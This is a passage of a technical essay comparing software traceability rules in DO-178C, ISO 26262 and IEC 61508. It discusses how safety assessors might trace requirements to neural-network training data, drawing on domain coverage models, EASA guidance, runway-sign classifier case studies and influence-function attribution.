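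*CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide from the British industry group The 61508 Association, shows more clearly how an assessor judges the links. It is for people who assess devices such as smart sensors and industrial controllers. At every SIL, the assessor checks that each software safety requirement has a unique identifier and a link to the relevant system requirements. Any requirement added or modified after the team fixed a baseline must trace to a change request. The guide also recommends that people should be able to trace any piece of code, design or test to a safety requirement. A simple numbering system may be enough.

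At higher SILs, the developer also needs stronger evidence that the links are complete. The guide uses three levels of rigour from the standard. R1 allows evidence with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as tests an engineer chose by judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that give high confidence, such as a coverage measurement. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. R1 is enough for SIL 1 and 2, SIL 3 calls for R2 where available, and SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available.

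For SSR-12 at R1, a reviewer might read the list of system requirements and judge that the software team had dropped none. At R2, the reviewer would need something like a checklist and a justification that its points together cover every system requirement. The reviewer still has to judge the link itself, but a second person can find out what the first one examined.

Assessors sample under IEC 61508 as they do in aviation, and the 61508 Association is more specific than the FAA about where to look. It advises them to concentrate on requirements that are difficult or often cause trouble, such as those involving timing, interfaces, mathematical algorithms and complex logic, and to sample more in any area where they find problems. It also advises them to be suspicious of a requirement that has gone through many versions, because repeated rewriting may mean that people could not agree on what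 it meant. An assessor who samples this way cannot use the fault rate in the sample as an estimate for the whole project.

The guide is partly an attempt to make assessors more consistent by giving an interpretation that goes beyond any one assessor's preferences. But it lists computer-aided specification tools as highly recommended at SIL 3 and, three pages later, as only recommended at that level, so two assessors could use it and reach different findings.

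### The three standards compared

The standards differ most in how they make their traceability rules stricter. As software becomes more safety-critical, DO-178C makes more links compulsory, ISO 26262 keeps the same links, and IEC 61508 recommends links more strongly.

| | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers link | System requirements, software requirements, source code, test cases, procedures and results | Each safety requirement to its source, its refinement or realisation, and its verification | System safety requirements to software safety requirements, then to architecture, design, tests and validation |
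| Smallest item | Source code at Levels A to C; at Level A, developers also check object code that has no direct source | A design element, often a software unit; no rule that every line needs a link | No fixed size; the 61508 Association recommends tracing pieces of code |
| How strictness grows | Level D omits the links through low-level requirements to code | Same links at every ASIL; stronger methods for writing and checking requirements at ASIL C and D | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, with more rigorous evidence |
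| Who assesses | Certification authority or its delegate, who may work for the developer | A safety assessor, inside or outside the company | An assessor inside or outside the company, often from a certification body |
| Independence of the assessor | The authority is separate from the developer and decides what to delegate | Rises with the ASIL, to independence from the responsible department at ASIL D | Rises from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4 |

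NASA's rule includes links from requirements to system hazards and recorded defects, which are not among DO-178C's six pairs. Links to defects let a team see which requirements repeatedly lead to problems. Earlier versions of the rule required only the link between a software requirement and its higher-level requirement. A later revision added the full table, in which the required links vary by software class.

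IEC 61508 defines the assessor's independence in the most detail. An *independent person* took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that did the work, and an *independent organisation* is separate from them in management and resources. A large company can therefore have an independent organisation within it, while a small one may have to hire an outside firm just to get an independent person.

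An independent person is enough at SIL 1, SIL 2 calls for an independent person or department, SIL 3 for an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 for an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, developers should lean towards the stricter option if the design is complex, the technology is new, or they have little experience with similar designs. A safety function built on a neural network would probably meet several of these conditions. For reviews of the software validation plan, the 61508 Association simply recommends the stricter option at both SIL 2 and SIL 3.

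ISO 26262 has a similar scale but does not require a functional safety assessment at ASIL A. At ASIL B, it recommends an assessment by someone other than the author of the work. At ASIL C, the assessor must come from outside the team and report to a different superior. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Many companies also use an outside certification body. NVIDIA names TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and exida as examples, and TÜV SÜD assessed some of NVIDIA's car products.

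Independence protects an assessor's judgement from pressure but does not provide better evidence. An outsider who samples 50 links is as likely to find a broken one as an equally skilled insider, though the outsider has less reason to ignore it.

### New editions

Both standards are under revision. The current edition of IEC 61508-3 dates from 2010. The committee circulated a draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), on 21 February 2025, and voting closed on 16 May 2025. In April 2026 a standards catalogue still listed the third edition as unpublished, with a publication date of 14 September 2026. The draft keeps Annex A, which contains the tables of techniques, binding and includes a binding annex on confidence in software tools. The committee warned that the text could still change.

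ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in 2018, and its committee had begun work on a third by 2025. Meanwhile, ISO has published a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

### Why projects lose their traces

These rules describe the record an assessor should receive. Software researchers have studied how people create and use such records, mostly outside certified projects.

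Gotel and Finkelstein published the best-known early account of traceability problems, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), based on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. They separated links that connect a requirements specification to the later design, code and tests from links that connect each requirement to the people, discussions and documents it came from. The practitioners blamed poor traceability for many problems, and Gotel and Finkelstein found that most of these arose because the second kind of link was missing. People often could not find out where a requirement had come from or whom to ask about it.

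They also explained why tools alone would not solve this. Recording the origin of a requirement takes time from the people who write it, while the benefit goes to someone else, perhaps years later. Projects therefore treat the work as optional and give it few resources. The evidence is practitioners' reports about their own work, so it doesn't measure how many links a typical project lacks. The explanation fits the Mars Polar Lander, whose designers did not know the reason for the missing requirement.

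ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-178C all concentrate on links after the specification. ISO 26262 covers the origin of requirements better than DO-178C does, because its chain of links starts with the hazard analysis.

Developers who record links only because an assessor will ask for them may do it late. Reconstructing the links after the software is finished may be expensive and sometimes impossible. An engineer who links a function to a requirement a year after writing the function has to guess, at least partly, what it was for. The finished matrix would look the same as one the team had kept up to date.

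### Traces in safety-critical projects

*Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) assessed traceability in seven safety-critical software systems. Its method builds a model from a safety guideline, showing the items a project should have and the links between them. It then compares this model with the project's own data to find missing paths, redundant links and inconsistencies. None of the systems had traceability that fully conformed to the guidelines relevant to it.

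"Fully" is a strict criterion, because one missing path is enough to fail it, and seven projects are a small sample. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, finding no conforming project among seven would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with as many as a third of all projects conforming:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35.$$

Still, the finding suggests that complete records are not the norm. The researchers compared records with guidelines but did not test whether the gaps made any of the systems less safe.

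For a comparison with training-data attribution, the more important limit is that the method checks only whether a link exists where the guideline requires one, so a wrong link between two items of the right kind would pass. If somebody had linked SSR-12 to the function that turns on the brake light, the software requirement would still have a function below it, and somebody would have to read both items to find the mistake.

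An assessor usually follows several links in a row, so small error rates add up. Suppose that 95% of links are correct and that errors occur independently, which is a convenient assumption rather than a measured figure. A thread with five links would then be correct throughout in only

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

of cases. Errors in real projects probably cluster in badly managed parts, which would leave more threads intact than this calculation suggests but make the worst parts worse.

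### Effects on developers and defects

In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015), Mäder and Egyed tested whether traces help people who maintain software. They gave 71 participants maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with traces for only half of the tasks. The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the result would depend less on their programming skills. With traces, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

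This was a controlled experiment, so the difference is good evidence that the traces caused the improvement. The experiment measured how well people found and changed the right code. It did not test whether traces help an assessor judge if the evidence is sufficient, or how people perform with a record full of wrong links, which could send them confidently to the wrong function.

In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Rempel and Mäder studied how traceability relates to defects in 24 medium to large open-source projects. They identified four activities in which developers use traces while implementing requirements, and measured how completely each project's links supported each activity. They then related these measures to the number of defects using a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts. More complete traces were associated with a lower defect rate for three of the four activities.

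This result is correlational, although Rempel and Mäder describe it as an effect of traceability. A careful team may both keep better links and write better code, and the regression controls only for the differences between projects that the researchers measured. Mäder and Egyed's experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible, because it shows one way links could prevent mistakes. Open-source projects usually have no assessor, so their developers have little reason to add links just to fill a matrix. Certified projects must fill the matrix, so completeness may be a weaker sign of good work there.

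On this evidence, an assessor should expect missing links even in a safety-critical project. The share of links that are wrong is largely unknown, because none of these four studies measured it in certified software. The standards use review to deal with such errors. A record linking training data to model behaviour therefore need not be flawless to match the records that certification already uses, but reviewers could not check its links just by reading the data and the behaviour.

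## Tracing requirements to training data

A record that traces a requirement to the behaviour of a trained model consists of links from the requirement to training data and links from the data to the behaviour. Linking requirements to training data resembles ordinary traceability, but a team must first decide which items of a machine-learning project count as design and which as code.

### What takes the place of design and code

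Aravantinos and Diehl looked for a machine-learning counterpart to each item of a DO-178C project. They kept system requirements, high-level requirements and executable object code unchanged. They replaced both the low-level requirements and the software architecture with the dataset, network architecture and learning configuration.

| Item in a DO-178C project | Counterpart for a neural network |
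|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference code, which engineers write, and weights, which training produces |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test datasets |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |
| Executable object code | Executable object code |

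*Inference code* does the network's arithmetic on a new input. Engineers can trace it to the network architecture in the usual way, but an assessor learns little from this, because the same code could find pedestrians or runway signs depending on the weights. This scheme reaches two of the possible depths that Borg listed, the architecture and the individual training examples. It links the weights only to the dataset version and settings that produced them.

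Testing also changes, because nobody expects a network to pass every test. In the overspeed example, a single failed test case required a fix. For a network, the developer has to state an acceptable failure rate, and the trace links the requirement to a percentage.

Aravantinos and Diehl limited their scheme to supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and to a fixed dataset. They concede that a fixed dataset is unrealistic for self-driving cars, whose developers collect data continually. Each new image would need its own justification, including some reason to think that it adds information the dataset lacked.

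### The domain coverage model

Their example is a requirement that the function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every image in the dataset would come from a town, so an engineer could link every image to this one requirement. The matrix would be complete in both directions and almost useless, because it would not show why any particular image was included.

Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a *domain coverage model* between the requirement and the data. It divides the intended operating conditions into parts such as "one-way street" and "roundabout". Engineers link each image to the part it illustrates, and each part to the requirement.

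The difficulty is choosing how fine the breakdown should be. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 images (the figures are invented).

| Breakdown | Images in each part | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Urban" only | 10,000 | Nothing about why any one image is there |
| Eight street types | 3,100 one-way streets, 240 roundabouts, and so on | Roundabouts may need more images |
| Eight street types, four kinds of weather, four times of day and ten kinds of obstacle | About 8 on average over 1,280 parts, and none in many | Very little, because most of the gaps are accidents of the breakdown |

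A part is too coarse if too many images trace to it and too fine if too few do. If the parts are too fine, the developer will never fill them all, so the links from requirement to data can't be complete. Aravantinos and Diehl leave "too many" and "too few" for each project to define. Counting images is probably not enough to define them. If roundabouts all look much alike, 240 images may be plenty, while 3,100 images of one-way streets may be too few if they all come from the same district.

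They also expect that engineers can often settle the breakdown only after collecting at least some of the data. This is odd for something that serves as a requirement, but they consider it acceptable because compliance with DO-178C depends on whether the finished items agree, not on the order in which the team produced them. The danger is that a breakdown based on the data will leave out whatever the data leaves out. If no photograph shows a tram stop, the people sorting the photographs will not think to add "tram stop" as a part, and the model will look fully covered. Engineers could reduce this risk by taking the parts from another source, such as street maps or accident statistics.

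The links can also be traced backwards, from the images to the model. An image that fits no part of the model is the counterpart of code with no requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a motorway inside the city limits, where the team may discover that its members disagree about what "urban" means. If they decide that the image doesn't belong, removing it takes more work than deleting two lines of C, because the image has already influenced the weights and the team has to retrain the network.

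The dataset also needs to cover relevant variation in the labels. If the network has to report where a pedestrian is standing, for example, the dataset should have pedestrians at the edges of the picture as well as in the middle.

The preprint includes the anonymous reviews from SAFECOMP. One reviewer thought the domain coverage model was much like existing descriptions of a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which engineers intend it to work. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that the two are similar when a network works directly on sensor data. Another reviewer raised a more damaging objection, that the links give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. This is correct, and the same would be true of the link between REQ_123 and f_1456 if nobody could read the function.

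### Tracing decisions instead of weights

A reviewer who can make nothing of an individual weight can still understand, Aravantinos and Diehl argue, why the engineers did what they did.

Engineers mostly develop a network by trial and error, repeatedly changing the architecture or learning configuration and measuring the result. Ordinary traceability ignores this history and checks only whether the final items agree. For a network, the history may be the only explanation available, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking each version to the previous one, with a measurement showing that the new one is better. The team needs a single metric suited to the function. For a detector, the metric might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse. If the team changes the metric partway through, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

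An invented chain for the pedestrian detector might look like this.

| Version | Change from the preceding version | Pedestrians found in the validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (a small standard network) | 88.0% |
| 2 | Two more layers | 91.5% |
| 3 | A different loss function | 91.9% |

Every step is an improvement, so the trace is in order. But if the validation images contain 1,000 pedestrians, the statistical uncertainty of a figure near 92% is about

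$$\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 1000} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 percentage points, and version 3 gained only 0.4. Measuring both versions on the same images makes the comparison somewhat sharper than this suggests. Even so, training version 2 again with a different random seed might have produced a gain of similar size. After a hundred steps like the last one, the chain could consist largely of lucky runs, each with a valid link.

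Developers can also cheat, as Aravantinos and Diehl admit. A developer could deliver only the last version and claim it was the first attempt. An assessor could require every chain to begin with a network from an approved catalogue of simple ones, but the developer could then link the last version straight to the first and omit those between. The assessor could then limit each step to, say, one added layer, but this might rule out good networks, because some architectures improve only after several added layers, and all the smaller versions are equally bad. Aravantinos and Diehl leave this problem unsolved. They also expect suppliers to object, since a network's full history may reveal trade secrets.

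The same reviewer who doubted the domain coverage model called this proposal an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. Another complained that the preprint described what a metric should be like without offering one. The proposal gives an assessor a record to read, but the only reason recorded for each decision is that a metric improved. If the detector misses a person pushing a bicycle, testing the old versions, if someone kept them, will show which one first did so but not why.

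### Why an item is there and what it did

A link from a roundabout image to the "roundabout" part of a requirement gives a reason for including the image. A person wrote the link, and another person can judge it by looking at the picture. The link would be just as sound if the network had never been trained. An attribution score is an estimate of how much the image changed the trained network's behaviour, and its calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted the image in the dataset.

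In conventional code the two rarely come apart, because a reviewer who reads a function to see whether it serves its requirement also sees roughly what it does. With training data they come apart easily:

- An image may belong in the dataset and have no noticeable effect, because the network handles roundabouts just as well without it.
- A set of images may belong there and teach the wrong thing. If the pedestrians in the roundabout pictures nearly always stand on zebra crossings, the network may come to rely on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere.
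- A batch of motorway pictures may have slipped in by mistake and made the network treat upright shapes beside the road as posts.

A reviewer checking the requirement links would catch the motorway pictures, if the sample included them, but not the zebra crossings. An attribution method might find both by ranking the images behind a missed pedestrian. Someone would still have to decide whether those images ought to be there, because two identical lists of scores could call for opposite remedies. The remedy for the motorway pictures is to remove them, while the remedy for the roundabouts is to add pictures of people crossing in other places.

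So an assessor needs both kinds of link, at least where much depends on the software. DO-178C comes close to allowing good test results to replace the second kind at Level D, but at stricter levels it also requires structural coverage. The developer of a neural network has no equivalent way to find behaviour that the test images never brought out.

### Training compared with compiling

Aravantinos and Diehl compare training software to a code generator, which writes code from a more abstract description. Engineers need some supporting argument before they can trust generated code, though they can at least read it. The compiler is a similar and tempting precedent. Engineers supply the dataset, architecture and learning configuration as a sort of source code, and a tool turns them into something the aircraft can run. Assessors have long accepted compiled code that no person wrote.

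The comparison between training and compiling holds for repeatability. A compiler normally produces the same object code from the same source and settings, and training with a complete learning configuration should likewise produce the same weights. An assessor could check this by asking the developer to repeat the training and comparing the two weight files.

The analogy between training data and source code breaks down over the Level A rule that developers must find and verify any object code that doesn't trace directly to source. In a compiled program such code is the exception, and developers can look for it by compiling representative pieces of source, because a compiler treats the same construct in much the same way wherever it appears, apart from some optimisation. A training image has no such fixed translation. Its effect on the weights depends on what the network has already learned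 from other images, so training a network on one picture of a roundabout would not show what that picture contributes when it is one of 10,000. Under the Level A rule, all the weights would therefore be untraceable code.

The developer would then have to verify that all of it is correct, and the comparison also fails here. The definition of a programming language specifies what each statement means, and so determines whether the compiler translated it correctly. A dataset specifies the correct answer only for its own images. For any other image, the only standard is the high-level requirement, so the developer would still have to test the network against that requirement.

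This is less of a problem below Level A, because the rule applies only at that level. But the ordinary links between low-level requirements and source code apply from Level C upwards, and in Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme these become links between the training data and the weights.

### What regulators and standards bodies are preparing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed its approach to machine learning partly with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting *W-shaped process*. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements refined on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a middle peak, where engineers check the trained model before they move it to the aircraft's hardware.

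Its steps run as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the machine-learning component.
2. They collect, label and process the training, validation and test datasets according to those requirements.
3. They fix the metrics, the candidate architectures and the training environment.
4. They train models and compare them on the validation data until they have one to put forward.
5. They evaluate this model on the test data and study how it fails.
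6. They implement it on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check that it still performs as it did before the move.
8. In an independent data and learning verification, they confirm that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements, including whether they are complete and representative.
9. They verify the requirements of the larger system.

Cima and colleagues keep the test data out of step 4 and warn that evaluating several models on the test data can invalidate the conclusions drawn from it. This gives some protection against any lucky improvements in a trial-and-error record, because a network that did best on the validation data by luck should do worse on new images.

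Steps 2 and 8 of the process cover the link from requirements to data. The process uses measured performance in place of a link from data to behaviour. EASA has taken the same approach in more recent statements. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. It suggests that authorities find out how applicants selected, labelled and protected their datasets, whether the data are representative, and how they verified the model. None of the questions it lists is about which data produced a given behaviour.

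The same paper's rule of thumb for qualifying tools would affect anyone offering attribution scores as evidence. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk.

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, which gives guidance on AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them. The proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) released in June with comments due by 12 August, adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. EASA has also begun to write rules. NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's summary, they respond to the European Union's AI Act and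 should later allow AI into further areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements specific to each domain.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a gap in the trace from the system's operational domain to the narrower domain of the machine-learning component and then to the neural networks inside it. EASA sets objectives for these items but gives only limited guidance on how to derive one from another and keep them traceable. A domain coverage model could fill part of this gap.

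Industry has been writing its own standard since 2019, through a joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee described the same gap: the low-level design that a machine develops does not trace directly to the function's purpose.

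At that stage, the committee chose to limit the risk. The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, up to Level C. Developers still have to do a hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment puts the function above Level C. Within those limits, the committee takes what it calls a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on how well the model performs against set thresholds and how much error the system can tolerate.

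SAE International and EUROCAE reported about 1,800 comments on ED-324 from a first ballot that ended in April 2025. They aimed to publish it in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans separate documents with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

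For carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, already extends ISO 26262 to machine learning. Embedded Computing Design's trade article *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) identifies two additions relevant to tracing. Developers must document and manage the operational design domain, which supplies the top level of a domain coverage model, and the safety argument must cover the quality and provenance of training data. An assessor could use the provenance record to question the training images, but not to learn how they affected the network.

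The article also says the new document is needed because ISO 26262 assumes deterministic software and machine learning breaks that assumption. This is only partly right, since a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The harder problem for an assessor is that no engineer wrote the rule that produces the answer.

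### Runway signs at Level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* gives the clearest picture of how the tracing objectives work in practice. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, built a neural network that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and went through the DO-178C objectives one at a time. The aircraft was hypothetical, and no authority assessed the work.

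They began with a version that reads signs aloud to the pilot. The pilot can still see the signs, so a failure would have only minor effects and Level D is enough. They found no public collection of airport-sign pictures, so they wrote a script that drove a flight simulator around four airports and labelled each view automatically. They kept 500 simulated images (55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing) and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

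For tracing, the team treated the training dataset as part of the high-level requirements. Colleagues reviewed whether the images were accurate, consistent and traceable to the network's written requirements, such as recognising signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. The team sorted the test images into folders, each named after the requirement its images covered.

Tracing requirements upward was easier than it would be in a real project. The team used one set of written requirements as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements, so they counted the objective of tracing one to the other as implicitly satisfied. Because there was no aircraft project above these requirements, the team declared all of them derived.

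The reviews may also have missed a mistake that no traceability link would reveal. The requirement for at least 95% "precision" defines it as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs actually present. This measure is usually called recall, and false detections do not lower it. The team also ran separate tests on pictures without signs, so the mistake probably did little harm.

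At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team examined the failures and most often found either too few training images for a particular condition or badly placed labels from the simulator. They corrected the data, trained again, and eventually measured above 99% on the combined test images. This was a kind of attribution by hand, in which the team guessed which shortage or error in the data caused a failure and then tested the guess by retraining. The results are weak evidence about any one cause, though, because the team was also enlarging the dataset from 100 to 500 images during these rounds.

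### Runway signs at Level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, the follow-up study by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, the system warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to enter a dangerous area, which puts it at Level C. The team wrote explicit data requirements that amount to a small domain coverage model. The datasets must contain pictures from three named airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three bands each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. Engineers tagged each file with its categories. A tool called DataTrace collected the tags, linked them in both directions with the requirements, and drew a matrix and a coverage chart. Reviewers sampled the matrix, much as an FAA reviewer samples threads.

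There are 20 categories here, and a few hundred images can easily fill them all. Combined, they make

$$3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}296$$

possible situations, and the 500 simulated images that the team reused from the Level D study could cover at most 39% of them. Some combinations don't matter, such as snow in San Diego. Others might, such as fog at dusk from the greatest distance, and coverage counted one category at a time can't reveal whether anyone has a picture of that.

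There are bigger mismatches between the requirements of the two studies. Under the system requirements, which the team carried over unchanged, signs must be recognised at up to 75 metres, but the data requirements cover only 10 to 16 metres. The system requirements also limit operation to clear visibility, while the data requirements include fog, rain and snow. The first study also used pictures from Anchorage, which is not on the new list of airports, so any that stayed in the reused set had no requirement to link to. These mismatches matter little in a demonstration whose figures the team chose arbitrarily. But every image could have correct tags, and every data requirement could have images, even though most of the required range had no data. To notice this, a reviewer would have to compare the data requirements with the system requirements, one level above the links that the tool manages.

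Level C also brings objectives for low-level requirements, and here the team's scheme differs from that of Aravantinos and Diehl.

| | Aravantinos and Diehl | Dmitriev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset stands in for | Low-level requirements, together with the architecture and learning configuration | High-level requirements, together with the written ones |
| Trained network stands in for | Source code | Low-level requirements and software architecture |
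| Tracing the dataset to written requirements becomes compulsory at | Level C | Level D |
| Tracing the trained network to the dataset becomes compulsory at | Level C | Level C |

Dmitriev and colleagues' choice is stricter at Level D, but both schemes face the same obstacle at Level C. Objective A-4.6 calls for low-level requirements that trace to high-level ones, which in the runway-sign project means tracing a trained network back to its training images. Objective A-2.5 calls for a list of derived low-level requirements, which here would be any network behavior not specified by the images or the written requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues considered it practically infeasible to identify these directly. They also compared their objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart to A-4.6 or A-2.5.

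The team worked around both objectives by adding a second network. The first network used the MATLAB environment and pictures from the first simulator. The second had a different architecture and developer, was implemented in Python, and used pictures from another simulator. A monitor compares their answers and marks the output as invalid if they name different signs or place the sign in clearly different positions. The team had argued in earlier work that each network then needs only Level D, where neither objective applies, while the whole system still meets Level C.

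Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they counted 14 as met directly, 4 as met by testing the model instead of the final code, and 5 as justified by the two-network design. Their detailed table assigns only four to that design: the two tracing objectives, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage. The table places a fifth objective, on how components exchange data and control, outside the study. Statement coverage is on the list because it means little for a network. Nearly every image runs nearly every line of the inference code, so a single test could come close to full coverage without providing any evidence about the weights.

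The two-network design is reasonable and protects against faults that no trace would have found, but it works only when the networks fail differently. Both learned from simulated pictures that the team collected under the same data requirements, so they might make the same error on a sign at 40 metres. The monitor is also lenient. It accepts two positions if the area shared by the two boxes is at least 32% of the area they cover together. The team chose this threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time, based on a fitted distribution of the overlap with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. That standard deviation must be a mistake, because values between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have one above about 0.47.

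The team postponed the most critical version of the system, which would steer an aircraft along the taxiways by itself at Level A or B.

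## Computing links from training data to behaviour

Researchers in training-data attribution compute links between a trained network and its training images, which Dmitriev and colleagues thought infeasible, although each link is an estimate. Their methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, but most are meant to approximate the same quantity, the leave-one-out effect.

### The leave-one-out effect

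*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits machine learning into three steps. A developer chooses the training data, runs a learning algorithm on it, and measures something about the resulting model. The measurement must be a single number. For the detector that overlooked a person pushing a bicycle, the number could be the loss on the image of that person with the correct label, which is high because the detector was wrong. Researchers call the case under examination the *query*.

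The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in this number when the developer removes the example and trains again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z') = \ell(z', \theta^*_{-z}) - \ell(z', \theta^*),$$

where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the query, $\theta^*$ the trained weights, and $\theta^*_{-z}$ the weights after training without $z$. A positive value means that removing the example makes the model worse on the query, so the example had helped. To explain the missed bicycle, a developer would look for negative values, which belong to images whose removal makes the detector more likely to see the person.

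The 10,000 extra training runs for a dataset of 10,000 images would be enough for any number of queries, since each retrained detector can process every image of interest. But a company that trains a large language model can hardly afford to repeat the training even once.

The leave-one-out effect also has a weakness that more computing power would not fix. If two nearly identical pictures taught the detector the same thing, removing just one of them may change almost nothing, so both will look irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect can miss what groups of examples do together and is very sensitive to training noise.

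### Deriving the influence function

An influence function approximates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation treats removing an example as gradually reducing its weight to zero.

1. Assume that training found the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

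$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

2. Give one example $z$ an additional weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta^*_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example completely.

3. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating this condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

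$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives of the average loss with one row and one column per weight. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

4. Multiply by the query gradient, which converts a movement of the weights into a change in the query loss, and set $\varepsilon = -1/n$:

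$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z', \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The last formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*)$ is the push that the example gives to each weight. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a movement of the weights, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The query gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z', \theta^*)^\top$ measures how much that movement affects the query's loss. Researchers often drop the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every example and so doesn't affect their order.

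### An example by hand

In a simple example, a model has a single weight $\theta$ and always predicts $\theta$. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on an example $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The mean minimises the average loss, so the trained model predicts 4.

The behaviour to explain is the prediction itself, so the query gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on an example is $\theta - z$, which is $4 - 10 = -6$ for the 10. The gradient rises by 1 whenever $\theta$ rises by 1, so the Hessian is 1. The influence estimate for removing the 10 is therefore

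$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5.$$

In fact, the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the prediction changes by exactly −2.

| Removed example | Training gradient | Influence estimate | Exact change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2 |

The estimate is a linear approximation around the full dataset, but the prediction does not change linearly with the weight on the 10. With an additional weight $\varepsilon$ on the 10, the prediction is exactly $(4 + 10\varepsilon)/(1 + \varepsilon)$. Its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is 6, and a quarter of that gives the estimate of 1.5. As the 10 loses weight, the total loss becomes less curved, so the prediction moves further than the linear estimate. Every estimate in the table is three quarters of the true value. With 10,000 numbers instead of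 four, each estimate would be 9,999/10,000 of the true value, so for a mean this error practically disappears.

The four estimates add up to zero, as they do at any minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. An influence score is therefore not a share of the behaviour, so we can't use these scores to say that the 10 caused 40% of the prediction.

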